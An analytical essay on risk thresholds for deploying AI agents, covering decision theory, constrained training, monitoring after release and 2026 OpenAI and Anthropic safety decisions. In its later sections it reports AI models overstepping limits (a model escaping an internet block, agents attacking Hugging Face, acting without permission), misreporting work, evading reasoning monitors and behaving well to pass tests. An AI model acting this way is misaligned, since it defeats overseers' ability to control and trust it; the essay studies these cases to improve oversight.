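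The same idea is easier to apply to a short list of finished policies. In the simulation described earlier, the system had a 2% chance per step of entering the adverse state, but nobody would know such a figure exactly. The cautious policy breaks the constraint only if the adverse state arrives at the first step, so its violation probability equals the chance per step. Its tail loss can't exceed 40, since no run ends below −40. With ε at 5% and κ at 40, it is admissible under every model in which the chance per step is 5% or less. The organisation therefore needs to know only whether that chance could plausibly be above 5%.

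## Whether the rule is consistent with expected utility theory

The admissibility rule breaks an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. As a result, an organisation that follows the rule can sometimes expect to do better by refusing free information. This objection would apply even if the organisation knew every probability exactly.

### The independence axiom

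Expected utility theory is about preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. A policy is a lottery in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Completeness says that a person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that the person's preferences don't run in circles. Continuity says that if one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some mix of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between. The fourth axiom is independence. For any lotteries L₁, L₂ and L₃, and any probability p above zero:

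L₁ is at least as good as L₂ if and only if (L₁ with probability p, otherwise L₃) is at least as good as (L₂ with probability p, otherwise L₃).

Since L₃ is the same on both sides, adding it shouldn't change the preference. Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Suppose ε is 5%. Policy P yields 10 and causes a violation in 8% of cases, and policy Q yields 6 and never causes one. P is inadmissible, so the organisation chooses Q. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen policy runs. If it doesn't, a third policy, R, runs instead. R yields 5 and never causes a violation.

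| Option | Average payoff | Violation probability | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 8% | No |
| Q | 6 | 0% | Yes |
| P or R, by coin toss | 7.5 | 4% | Yes |
| Q or R, by coin toss | 5.5 | 0% | Yes |

The organisation now chooses P, although R is the same in both mixes. This breaks the independence axiom. A tail-loss threshold can also break it. A policy with a 2% chance of losing 100, and no other losses, has a tail loss of 40 over the worst 5% of cases, so it fails a threshold of κ = 25. Mixing it half-and-half with a policy that never loses reduces the tail loss to 20, which passes.

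A fixed penalty per violation doesn't have this problem. P earns 4 more than Q and causes 0.08 more violations, so P is better whenever the penalty is below 50. The coin toss halves both differences, so it doesn't change which policy is better.

Abrahamsen and Aven (2008), in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*, show that using risk acceptance criteria may violate both independence and a weaker axiom, comonotonic independence, from rank-dependent utility theory. This theory lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and it requires independence only between options that rank the possible circumstances in the same order. They find the inconsistency greater for expected utility theory, but their result means that a defender of thresholds can't simply appeal to caution, because a cautious organisation could give the worst outcomes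 more weight without setting a fixed limit.

The usual argument for independence is that P and R never both run, so one can't affect how good the other is. Under a threshold they do interact, because R's low risk can offset P's. That makes sense if the limit is meant to keep down the total number of violations, since an organisation that runs P half the time causes half as many as one that always runs it, but less sense if the limit is meant to protect whoever is exposed when P runs, since they still face the full 8% risk.

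### Criticism of frequency-severity lines

Frequency-severity lines, which limit how often accidents of each size may happen, have a similar problem. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that these limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

Suppose a line allows accidents that kill at least n people to happen at most 0.01 / n times a year. System A can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens 0.00012 times a year. It fails because the line allows only 0.0001 such accidents a year. System B can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and accidents with at least n deaths happen exactly as often as the line allows, so it passes. But A kills 0.012 people a year on average and B kills 0.075, more than six times as many, and B's worst accident kills ten times as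 many people as A's.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, or the average harm from accidents. A regulator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can still use this rule. If the harm of an accident is the square of the number of deaths, the expected harm is 1.2 for A and about 20 for B. But minimising harm alone would favour building neither system, so a regulator who has to approve or reject a single plant must also estimate its benefits. Regulators probably use a line on a graph partly because it lets them avoid making that estimate.

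### How free information can lower the value achieved

Someone who maximises expected utility never loses by receiving free information, because they can always ignore it. A threshold can change this.

Suppose an agent has a 4% chance in each task of meeting a hostile state, such as an attack. If it acts autonomously, the organisation earns 10 and the agent causes a violation only in the hostile state. If an employee supervises it, the organisation earns 6 and the agent never causes a violation. With the threshold ε at 5%, autonomy is admissible and the organisation earns 10.

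Now suppose a free and perfect test detects the hostile state before each task. The organisation must supervise the 4% of tasks that are hostile, because autonomy would certainly cause a violation in them. Its average earnings fall to 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 6, or 9.84. A less accurate test that divides the tasks into two equal groups, with risks of 6% and 2%, lowers average earnings further, to 8, because the organisation must supervise the whole first group.

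These payoffs leave out the harm that violations cause. The perfect test prevents every violation and the partial test prevents three-quarters of them, but neither gets any credit for it. The comparison changes once each violation costs something:

| Harm per violation | No test | Partial test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 9.84 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 9.84 |
| 80 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.84 |

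The perfect test is worth having if a violation does more than 4 units of harm. The partial test is worth having only if a violation does more than about 67 units of harm, because the organisation gives up 4 units on each task in the first group to avoid a 6% risk of a violation. Information therefore lowers the value achieved only if the threshold is stricter than the harm justifies, given what the organisation has just learned. Including the harm in the utility figures, as Duffey's simulation at least partly does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

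This gives organisations a bad incentive. A company under a 5% limit might not install an attack detector, because the detector would oblige it to supervise more tasks. A regulator who imposes such a limit should therefore also specify which tests the company must run.

### Blau's dilemma

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found this problem in chance-constrained programming. In Blau's example, partial and perfect information both had negative value, and perfect information was worse. The same order holds for the agent above if we change the partial test. Suppose the test flags 1% of tasks, which have a 10% risk, and the rest have a risk of about 3.9%. The organisation supervises the flagged tasks and earns 9.96, which is 0.04 less than it earns with no test. With the perfect test, it earns 0.16 less.

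Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma*, were not persuaded by the dilemma, which they described as something Blau believed he had derived from what he called the basic model. They also complained that he only hinted at his wider objections about Bayesian and classical statistics.

The argument resumed ten years later. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, used a Bayesian approach to study what a random sample is worth to a planner, and extended the results to chance constraints. He gave the planner a utility function, under which information never had negative value. LaValle (1987), in a *Response* to that paper, objected that maximising this utility function was not equivalent to solving the original problem, so the result didn't refute examples such as Blau's. Jagannathan, in *Response*,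 gave a counterexample and said that LaValle's claim that the utility function must be linear in one of its terms relied on a wrongly stated result. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

LaValle's main objection seems sound, whoever was right about the technical result. Expected utility is linear in probability, so each extra percentage point of violation risk must count the same. Under a 5% threshold, the first five points don't count at all and the sixth is prohibited, so no utility function reproduces the threshold, as Arzac found for limits on ruin. A proof that information is harmless under some utility function therefore doesn't show that it is harmless under a threshold.

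Other critics attacked chance constraints more broadly. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared them with stochastic programming with recourse, which models what a planner does after something goes wrong and what that costs. With this method, a heating-oil company would estimate the cost of emergency supplies instead of choosing an acceptable chance of running out. Hogan and colleagues called chance-constrained programming seriously deficient as a modelling technique and found little evidence that people applied it carefully enough. Charnes and Cooper (1983) said in their *Response* that the critics' analysis of their artificial example was wrong. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, Hogan and colleagues (1984) called this a side issue that did not affect their conclusions.

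Recourse is a good alternative when the damage can be repaired at a known cost. For example, a company can estimate what it would pay to correct a wrong refund or notify customers of a leak. But no later action makes up for a death, so a planner who used recourse for fatal harms would still have to choose a price for a death.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that anyone who violates independence while satisfying the other axioms will sometimes prefer to decline free information, so the problem is not peculiar to chance constraints. In the example of P, Q and R, if the organisation chooses before the coin toss, it chooses P and expects to earn 7.5. If it first learns that R won't run, it has to choose between P and Q. P's violation probability is now 8%, so it chooses Q. It can foresee this, so it expects to earn only 5.5 if it learns the result first,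 and therefore prefers to choose without learning it.

The argument assumes that the information costs nothing and changes only the organisation's probability estimates. By design, this excludes other reasons for avoiding a test, such as fear of legal responsibility. The argument also assumes that the organisation can't commit itself in advance to running P. If it could, learning the result of the toss would do no harm. Wakker admits that the argument may seem circular, and says it can be read as a proposal about what a theory of choice should require.

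### Applying the threshold to the whole plan

An organisation can make such a commitment by applying ε once to its whole plan, instead of again after each signal. In the example with the hostile state, acting autonomously whatever the test shows has a violation probability of 4%. This plan meets the threshold and earns 10, so the test can't make the organisation worse off.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) likewise compares whole plans. The plans available after a signal include those that ignore it, so the best of them can't be worse than the best plan without the signal. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) shows how to apply a chance constraint to a whole plan. The method considers every possible sequence of chance events and decisions, and requires the total probability of the acceptable sequences to be at least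 a set level.

However, with a perfect test, the best plan under this limit is to let the agent act autonomously even when the organisation knows that it will cause a violation. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives an example of the same problem. Someone wants to be broke for no more than 30% of the time before retirement, on average. If they win the lottery, they can save the money or squander it. When the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan that meets the limit is to squander it, because a win is so unlikely that what they do afterwards barely affects the average. Similarly, a state that occurs in 4% of tasks can't by itself break a 5% limit, whatever the agent does in it.

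A limit on the whole plan can also be too strict. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv in which a system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. There is a 50% chance that the system ends up in a situation where it unavoidably spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, the operator chooses between earning $10 and $20 per step, and the $20 option spends 10% of its time in bad states. That option would meet the limit by itself, but it would bring the whole plan to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. The operator therefore has to take the $10 option because of a situation that didn't occur.

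One way to make sense of this is to calculate how much of the limit remains. The unlucky half uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, and the other 2.5 allow the system to spend 5% of its time in bad states in the lucky half. The $10 option is the best choice under that tighter limit. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) also resolves Haviv's example, using a quantity called "risk-to-go" to find a plan the operator has no reason to abandon partway. But keeping track of what remains doesn't help with the lottery, where the winner has more than enough of the limit left to squander everything.

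Chong and colleagues conclude that limits should apply only to the consequences of decisions that somebody controls. The operator may then take the $20 option, and the lottery winner has to save. For an AI agent, this means applying the limit in each situation the agent can recognise and respond to. But that is the same as applying the limit after each signal, so free information can again lower the value achieved.

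It is hard to avoid choosing between applying ε after each signal and applying it to the whole plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammond proved in 1988 that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will, over time, either be inconsistent or care about something other than consequences. An organisation that applies ε after each signal is inconsistent, because it would like to promise to ignore the signal but won't ignore it once it arrives. An organisation that applies ε to the whole plan cares about something other than consequences, because it lets risks in situations that never arose affect what it does now.

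A reasonable compromise is to set a limit of 5% for the whole plan and a looser one, such as 10%, for any situation the system can recognise. The agent may then act autonomously in both groups of the partial test, so that test no longer causes any loss. With the perfect test, the organisation still has to supervise the hostile tasks. It loses 0.16 units per task and prevents 0.04 violations, or 4 units per violation prevented, which is a small loss to accept to avoid knowingly causing harm.

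### Practical defences of a threshold

These inconsistencies matter less if expected utility theory is a poor guide to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four main challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Organisations also have practical reasons for preferring a threshold. Some of these reasons support a strict limit, but others support only a large penalty for violations.

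People may be unable to agree on how bad a violation is. In the example with the hostile state and no test, autonomy and supervision are equally good if a violation costs 100. If estimates range from 200 to 2,000, everyone should choose supervision, and they don't need to agree on a number. If estimates range from 50 to 500, a threshold settles the matter only by tacitly favouring one side. Disagreement therefore supports a threshold as a convenient substitute for a high price. Someone who thinks that no exchange rate exists between money and a violation rejects the completeness axiom and could reasonably prefer a limit to any price, but this view doesn't determine where the limit should be.

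Uncertainty about probabilities doesn't require a threshold either. Iskandar describes a cautious rule, Γ-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected value under any plausible set of probabilities and selects the highest. Suppose the hostile state has a probability between 1% and 10%, and a violation reduces utility by 50. Autonomy's expected value is then between 5 and 9.5, while supervision's is always 6, so the rule selects supervision. The rule requires an estimate of the harm from violations but no limit on them, and it can be very conservative when the range of probabilities is wide.

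The case for a strict limit is stronger when the people harmed don't share the gain. Suppose autonomy earns a company 4 more per task and has a 4% chance of costing a customer 50. The expected harm is 2, which is less than the gain, so expected utility favours autonomy even if the customer gets none of the benefit. If the company can fully compensate its customers, making it pay for the harm may be enough. But someone who dies can't be compensated, and many people would say that a person's rights shouldn't depend on how much others would gain by violating them. On that view, a strict limit is justified, but it should apply to each person's risk, not to the average risk.

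Another defence of the threshold is that companies have a motive to understate harm. If a violation really costs 150, the company should supervise the agent, but it can justify autonomy by claiming that the cost is 90. Under a 3% threshold, the claimed cost doesn't matter, and to justify autonomy the company would have to understate the violation probability, which outsiders can test. But a regulator could also prevent this by setting the price at 150. The motive to understate harm is therefore a reason for someone other than the company to set the number, whether it is a limit or a price.

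But a limit is easier to audit than a price. An auditor can check a limit using only the violation probability, whereas checking that a company has applied a price correctly also requires knowing how much each policy earns, and the company could exaggerate the benefits of the policy it prefers. This is a good reason to apply a threshold strictly once it is in force.

### Constraints that take moral priority

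On some moral views, no amount of ordinary benefit justifies certain harms. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, calls one requirement lexically prior to another if we must uphold it no matter how many times we violate the other as a result. For example, many people think it would be wrong to kill an innocent person, however many mild headaches that would prevent. Smith asks whether decision theory can represent this view, but doesn't argue that the view is correct.

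Giving a death infinite disutility doesn't work. A medicine with a 20% chance of killing the patient would be no worse than one with a 1% chance, since the expected harm of both would be infinite. A better method is to compare options first by expected deaths, and by headaches only if the expected deaths are equal. This favours the safer medicine, but it also prohibits a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, because any drive has some chance of killing someone.

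Smith therefore considers adding a threshold below which people may ignore a risk, an idea he takes from Chad Lee-Stronach. The result is close to the admissibility rule, since ordinary benefits decide the matter only when the risk of death is below the threshold. Of the defences discussed here, this comes closest to justifying a strict threshold in principle. But it justifies only thresholds low enough for the remaining risk to be negligible, and few people would call a 5% risk of death negligible.

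The rule violates the independence axiom because it tolerates small risks. Strict priority alone satisfies independence and gives up only continuity. An organisation that tolerated no risk would therefore be consistent, but it could hardly deploy anything.

Another difficulty with ignoring small risks is that whether a risk counts as small depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith gives the example of a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls, and the asbestos is equally likely to be blue or brown. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the homeowner can't ignore the risk of asbestos, but can ignore the risks of blue and brown asbestos separately, because each is 1 in 20,000. If the homeowner divides the outcomes finely enough, every one falls below the threshold and the homeowner has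 none left to compare. The admissibility rule avoids this problem if an organisation counts a breach of any constraint as a violation, but not if the organisation gives each of 20 constraints its own ε.

A very large penalty for violations also has a weakness, because remote possibilities can dominate the decision. Smith imagines a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless he gets someone's wallet. Even if the chance that he can do it is only one in a billion, a war that would kill several billion people amounts to several expected deaths, so expected utility favours handing over the wallet. Ignoring risks below a threshold avoids this result. Smith doesn't consider such cases decisive against expected utility theory, and an organisation would need a good reason to dismiss a small probability of a real catastrophe.

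Smith also doubts that probability is the right measure of which risks people may ignore. Most people would drive to the pharmacy but wouldn't enter an innocent person in a lottery that kills the winner, even if it had so many tickets that the person was less likely to die than someone on the road. His explanation is that a fatal accident on a short drive would require something abnormal, such as brake failure, while the drawing of that person's ticket would need no special explanation. He calls risk measured in this way "normic". Dividing an outcome into smaller parts doesn't reduce its normic risk, so the asbestos problem doesn't arise.

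For the refund agent, this view would distinguish between two policies that each leak data in one task in a million. The first leaks only if a filter fails. The second has no filter and occasionally writes a customer's address, because language models choose their words partly at random. A leak from the second policy needs no special explanation, so the organisation couldn't ignore the risk, however rare such leaks were. An auditor would find it much harder to measure how abnormal a leak is than how often leaks happen. But an organisation that takes the distinction seriously could require every known route to a serious violation to have a safeguard that must fail first, and apply ε to the risk that remains.

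## What to do when no policy passes, and after release

If an organisation holds to its thresholds, sometimes every candidate will fail. Suppose the refund company receives 100,000 requests a month and allows 10 leaks per 100,000. On average, the agent leaks data 4.5 times in the 90,000 ordinary requests and 50 times in the 10,000 with attached files. The total of 54.5 is more than five times the limit.

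The company can narrow the agent's work, add safeguards, refer some cases to employees, retrain the agent or keep it out of use. The table gives invented figures for every option except retraining. An employee needs six minutes per request and leaks data in 2 of every 100,000 requests, or 100 of every 100,000 when rushed.

| Arrangement | Leaks per 100,000 requests | Employee hours a month | Meets the limit? |
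|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handles everything | 54.5 | 0 | No |
| Same, with a filter that stops 80% of leaks | 10.9 | 0 | No |
| Agent declines requests with attachments | 4.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Employees handle attachments, with enough time | 4.7 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Employees handle attachments, rushed | 14.5 | 400 | No |
| Employees handle everything, with enough time | 2 | 10,000 | Yes |

Combinations are worth trying too. The filter narrowly fails by itself, but if the agent also declined a fifth of the requests with attachments, the total would fall to about 8.9.

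Narrowing the work is usually quickest, because the company already has test results for each kind of request. But a category may look safe in those results only by chance, so the company should confirm the narrower policy with new tests. Customers may also get round the restriction, for example by pasting a file's contents into a message. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which makes it hard to know whether a restriction on tasks or users will work.

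### Duffey's search for a challenger

Duffey proposes a certificate procedure that automates part of this search. It evaluates the policy in use, called the "champion", and its possible replacements, called "challengers", in the same scenarios. Challengers may have fewer tools, refer more cases to people or act more cautiously. If no policy passes, the procedure returns "escalate" or "abort", with a certificate that lists the constraints the policies broke. The certificate also records whether the organisation applied its limits to the estimates or to more conservative confidence bounds.

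The paper's two versions of the rule differ on escalation. In the act, escalate or abort rule, the system refers a decision to a human only if doing so is itself admissible. In the challenger search, it may refer the decision because the list is empty, without testing what happens next. The first version is safer. An organisation can follow it by including referral and inaction among the candidates from the start.

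The first version also has a gap. Read literally, it aborts an admissible policy whenever a slightly better one exists, because only the best policy may act and only inadmissible policies lead to escalation. Duffey presumably intends the system to switch to the better policy, but a programmer would have to add that step.

### Testing the fallback

In Duffey's example of a tool-using agent, escalating and aborting have a fixed cost and eliminate the risk of catastrophe. Elsewhere, Duffey says human intervention reduces tail risk without eliminating it, and that its effect depends on how quickly and reliably people intervene.

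In the earlier simulation, the aggressive policy had a 7.76% violation probability. Suppose a supervisor has an independent 10% chance of noticing the adverse state at each step, and stops the run after that step with no further gains or losses. The violation probability then falls to about 1.6%, because a run needs at least 15 adverse steps to break the constraint. If instead one supervisor in ten understands the warning signs and stops the run at once, while the other nine never do, the violation probability is about 7.0%. In both cases the supervisor notices the problem at the first step 10% of the time, so a test of single steps would not distinguish them.

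Kaptein and colleagues raise two further problems with human approval. The agent may already have broken a rule before it asks, and an attacker could lead it to the approval request through steps that each look harmless. They treat approval as one more step in the agent's path, and argue that the organisation still has to decide when to ask for it and what to show the reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the final email can't tell that the agent has just read a confidential file.

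Admissibility also depends on capacity. In the table, the service is admissible when employees have 1,000 hours, but not when the same employees have only 400.

Keeping the agent out of use can also cause harm. Suppose the company has no spare employees, so 100,000 customers wait an extra month for their money, and 1 in 1,000 misses a rent payment as a result. The company has harmed 100 people to prevent about 55 leaks. A leak may be worse than a missed payment, but the company has to estimate both harms to know whether it is.

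If the company also had a limit on late refunds, doing nothing would break it, so no option would be admissible. Duffey's order of priorities wouldn't help, because it ranks only policies that have passed. An organisation should decide in advance which limit to relax first, by how much, and who can approve the exception. People deciding during an emergency are likely to relax whichever limit is most expensive to keep.

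### Training under a constraint

Retraining can add a better policy to the list. Constrained reinforcement learning uses the adjustable penalty described earlier, here written λ and multiplied by the violation probability. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

new λ = old λ + step × (measured violation probability − ε), with a minimum of zero

Suppose a policy with violation probability p earns 40p − 200p² more than one that takes no risks. For a given λ, the best choice is p = (40 − λ) / 400. With ε at 5% and a step of 200, training proceeds as follows:

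| Round | λ | Violation probability | Utility gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5% | 1.88 |
| 3 | 15 | 6.25% | 1.72 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 5.63% | 1.62 |
| 5 | 18.75 | 5.31% | 1.56 |

The violation probability approaches 5% but never reaches it, so the policy is inadmissible whenever the developer stops. Training towards a stricter limit solves this. With a target of 4%, the violation probability falls to 4.75% in the fourth round. Larger steps can prevent the probability from settling. With a step of 800, it alternates between 10% and zero as λ alternates between 0 and 40. The average over the rounds is the intended 5%, but the developer can release only one of the two policies unless it mixes them at random.

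Safe RLHF applies this method to language models. People judge the helpfulness and harmfulness of responses separately, and two scoring models learn to predict their judgements. The algorithm raises the helpfulness score, while the multiplier keeps the average harm score within a limit. Many very safe responses can offset a few dangerous ones in this average, so it isn't a violation probability.

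A policy trained this way still needs an independent test because it may have learned to exploit errors in the measurement. Suppose the detector used in training catches 60% of violations. A measured rate of 5% then means a true rate of 8.3%. If training shifts the policy towards violations that are harder to detect, and the detector catches only 25% of them, the true rate is 20%, even though the measured rate and λ are unchanged. The test therefore needs new cases and, ideally, a different detector or human reviewers.

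OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows that training can help, but it followed several changes, from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence for any one method. The ratio also can't be compared with ε, because it doesn't give the rate of flags per task. If Sol received 540 flags, Astra's rate would be about 1 in 200 tasks, but if Sol received 54, it would be about 1 in 2,000. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show, and Transformer, a publication about AI, raised the concern that Astra behaves well partly to pass the tests.

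### Counting violations after release

Once a policy is in use, the organisation will want to check its record every day, but each extra check adds a chance of error, just as extending a failed test does. If an agent leaks data at exactly the limit of 1 in 10,000 tasks, applying an ordinary 5% test after the first leak and again after the second gives an 8.6% chance of a false alarm. The chance keeps rising if the organisation repeats the test after each further leak.

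A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score that starts at 1. To detect a rate of 4 in 10,000, the company multiplies the score by 4 (0.0004 / 0.0001) after each leak and by 0.9997 (0.9996 / 0.9999) after each clean task. As long as the true rate is at or below the limit, the score does not grow on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, and the same bound applies to the score. The company can therefore check after every task and withdraw the agent if the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

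Suppose the company restarts the score when it updates the agent's model, and the following leaks occur:

| Leak | Tasks since the update | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,100 | 2.1 |
| Second | 6,400 | 2.3 |
| Third | 9,000 | 4.3 |
| Fourth | 11,500 | 8.1 |
| Fifth | 12,800 | 22 |

The fifth leak pushes the score above 20, so the company withdraws the updated agent, probably on the fourth day of the month.

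Counting leaks against a risk budget would have raised an alarm later. The limit allows 10 leaks a month, and at this pace the agent would have used them up after about 25,600 tasks. But the budget can detect slower deterioration that the score may miss. At 2 leaks per 10,000 tasks, twice the limit, the score tends to shrink and may never reach 20, while the budget runs out halfway through the month. The budget alone gives many false alarms, since an agent exactly at the limit exceeds 10 leaks in 42% of months. It seems sensible to use the score to trigger withdrawal and the budget to trigger a review or a restriction on the agent's tasks.

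Both counts depend on detecting the leaks. If half of them come to light only months later, five known leaks probably mean ten. A falling count may also mean that the monitor has got worse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that monitoring works only if a model's reasoning and actions reveal its mistakes. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, evaded monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. An organisation can check its monitor by planting known violations among the records and counting how many the monitor finds.

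Someone also has to act on the alarm. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about 2.5 hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A service that handles a million tasks a day would complete about 104,000 in that time. OpenAI has since built a central system, Control Room, that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026).

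An automatic pause is safer than waiting for a meeting, provided that someone or something else can handle the work. If the refund company sent every request to its employees, they would need about 330 hours a day, so it would do better to return to the last version that passed, if that version is still admissible.

### Changes that require a new test

A test result applies to the policy and conditions the organisation tested. Kaptein and colleagues propose recording a digital fingerprint of each agent's definition, including its instructions and tools. The system recalculates the fingerprint before every task and refuses to run an agent whose definition has changed until someone registers it again. This detects a tool that an employee quietly adds, but it misses a supplier's update to the underlying model if the definition names only the supplier's service. It also misses changes an agent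 makes to itself during a task. A company should therefore fix the model version in its contract and rerun a set of standard tests on a schedule.

A new user group can invalidate the result even if the software stays the same. Suppose the share of requests with attachments doubles to 20%. The policy in which employees handle these requests has a leak rate of only 4.4 per 100,000 if the employees have enough time, but they now need 2,000 hours instead of 1,000. If they still have only 1,000, they will have to rush, and the policy may fail. Monitoring should therefore include the mix of requests and the length of the employees' queue, which can give a warning before any leak occurs.

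OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and some that it uses only internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. Six months is a long gap if nothing else triggers a review, because OpenAI released three versions of its GPT-6 models between September and November.

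### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI twice had to decide whether to keep to its limits when doing so was expensive. After its agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds. It restarted a large training run on 28 August under new requirements. A month later, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

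Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Mint adds that the model sometimes continued without asking for permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. But it had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh the usefulness of that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

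None of these statements includes a number. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original report didn't identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about coding work, and OpenAI could have set numerical limits on these. It may have done so internally, but outsiders can't tell whether it scrapped the launch because the model missed a fixed score, because it did worse than the previous version, or because the people in charge were worried.

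The decision was also easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company with no other product, which would have had far more reason to release the model anyway. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a day after news of the shelving. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, notes that Astra remained the stronger model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, Sol nearly matched Astra at a fifth of the price. The outcome resembles Duffey's search in that the champion was blocked and a weaker model was in use, though nothing in the announcements suggests that OpenAI chose Sol as a replacement.

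OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, with their internet access cut off. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that the model was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". Infobae reports that in early tests the model was also worse at resisting attempts to bypass its rules, and that OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response.

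Poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 was released, although it would also have failed a rule that a new model must do at least as well as the last one on every safety test. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 and well within a sensible limit. A published limit would have let others check whether it was.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than leaving the decision to the product team, but both bodies belong to the OpenAI organisation.

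### Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, before the company had to apply it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition has no numerical threshold, and it depends on the company's market position instead of the risk from its model. In terms of the admissibility rule, the company removed a fallback and left open what happens when no policy passes.

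The best argument for the change is that a pause may send users to a more dangerous product. Of the two equally busy companies compared earlier, one has 10 accidents a day and the other has 30. If the safer company stops, it prevents 10 accidents a day, but each tenth of its users who switch to the other company adds 3. The pause increases the total if more than a third of its users switch, which is a real possibility when the products are similar. But every company without a clear lead can make the same argument, and no company will pause if they all do.

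A joint pause avoids that problem. In September, Anthropic's leadership urged AI companies to slow development, and OpenAI's chief executive supported the idea. That is consistent with the February change, since a company loses less by pausing if its competitors pause too. Until companies agree to a joint pause, Anthropic can relax its threshold when competition is closest, which is also when a company has most reason to skimp on safety.

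### Passing without reducing the risk

An organisation can keep its rule, appear to meet it and still cause as much harm as before. Suppose the refund service leaks data 12 times in 100,000 requests, with a limit of 10 per 100,000. Eight of the leaks involve the 10,000 requests with attachments. Any of the following changes would let it pass:

| What the company changes | Leaks counted | Requests counted | Rate per 100,000 | Limit |
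|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 100,000 | 12 | 10 |
| Excludes four leaks that the recipient deleted | 8 | 100,000 | 8 | 10 |
| Counts 50,000 automatic status messages as requests | 12 | 150,000 | 8 | 10 |
| Moves attachments to a "pilot": main service | 4 | 90,000 | 4.4 | 10 |
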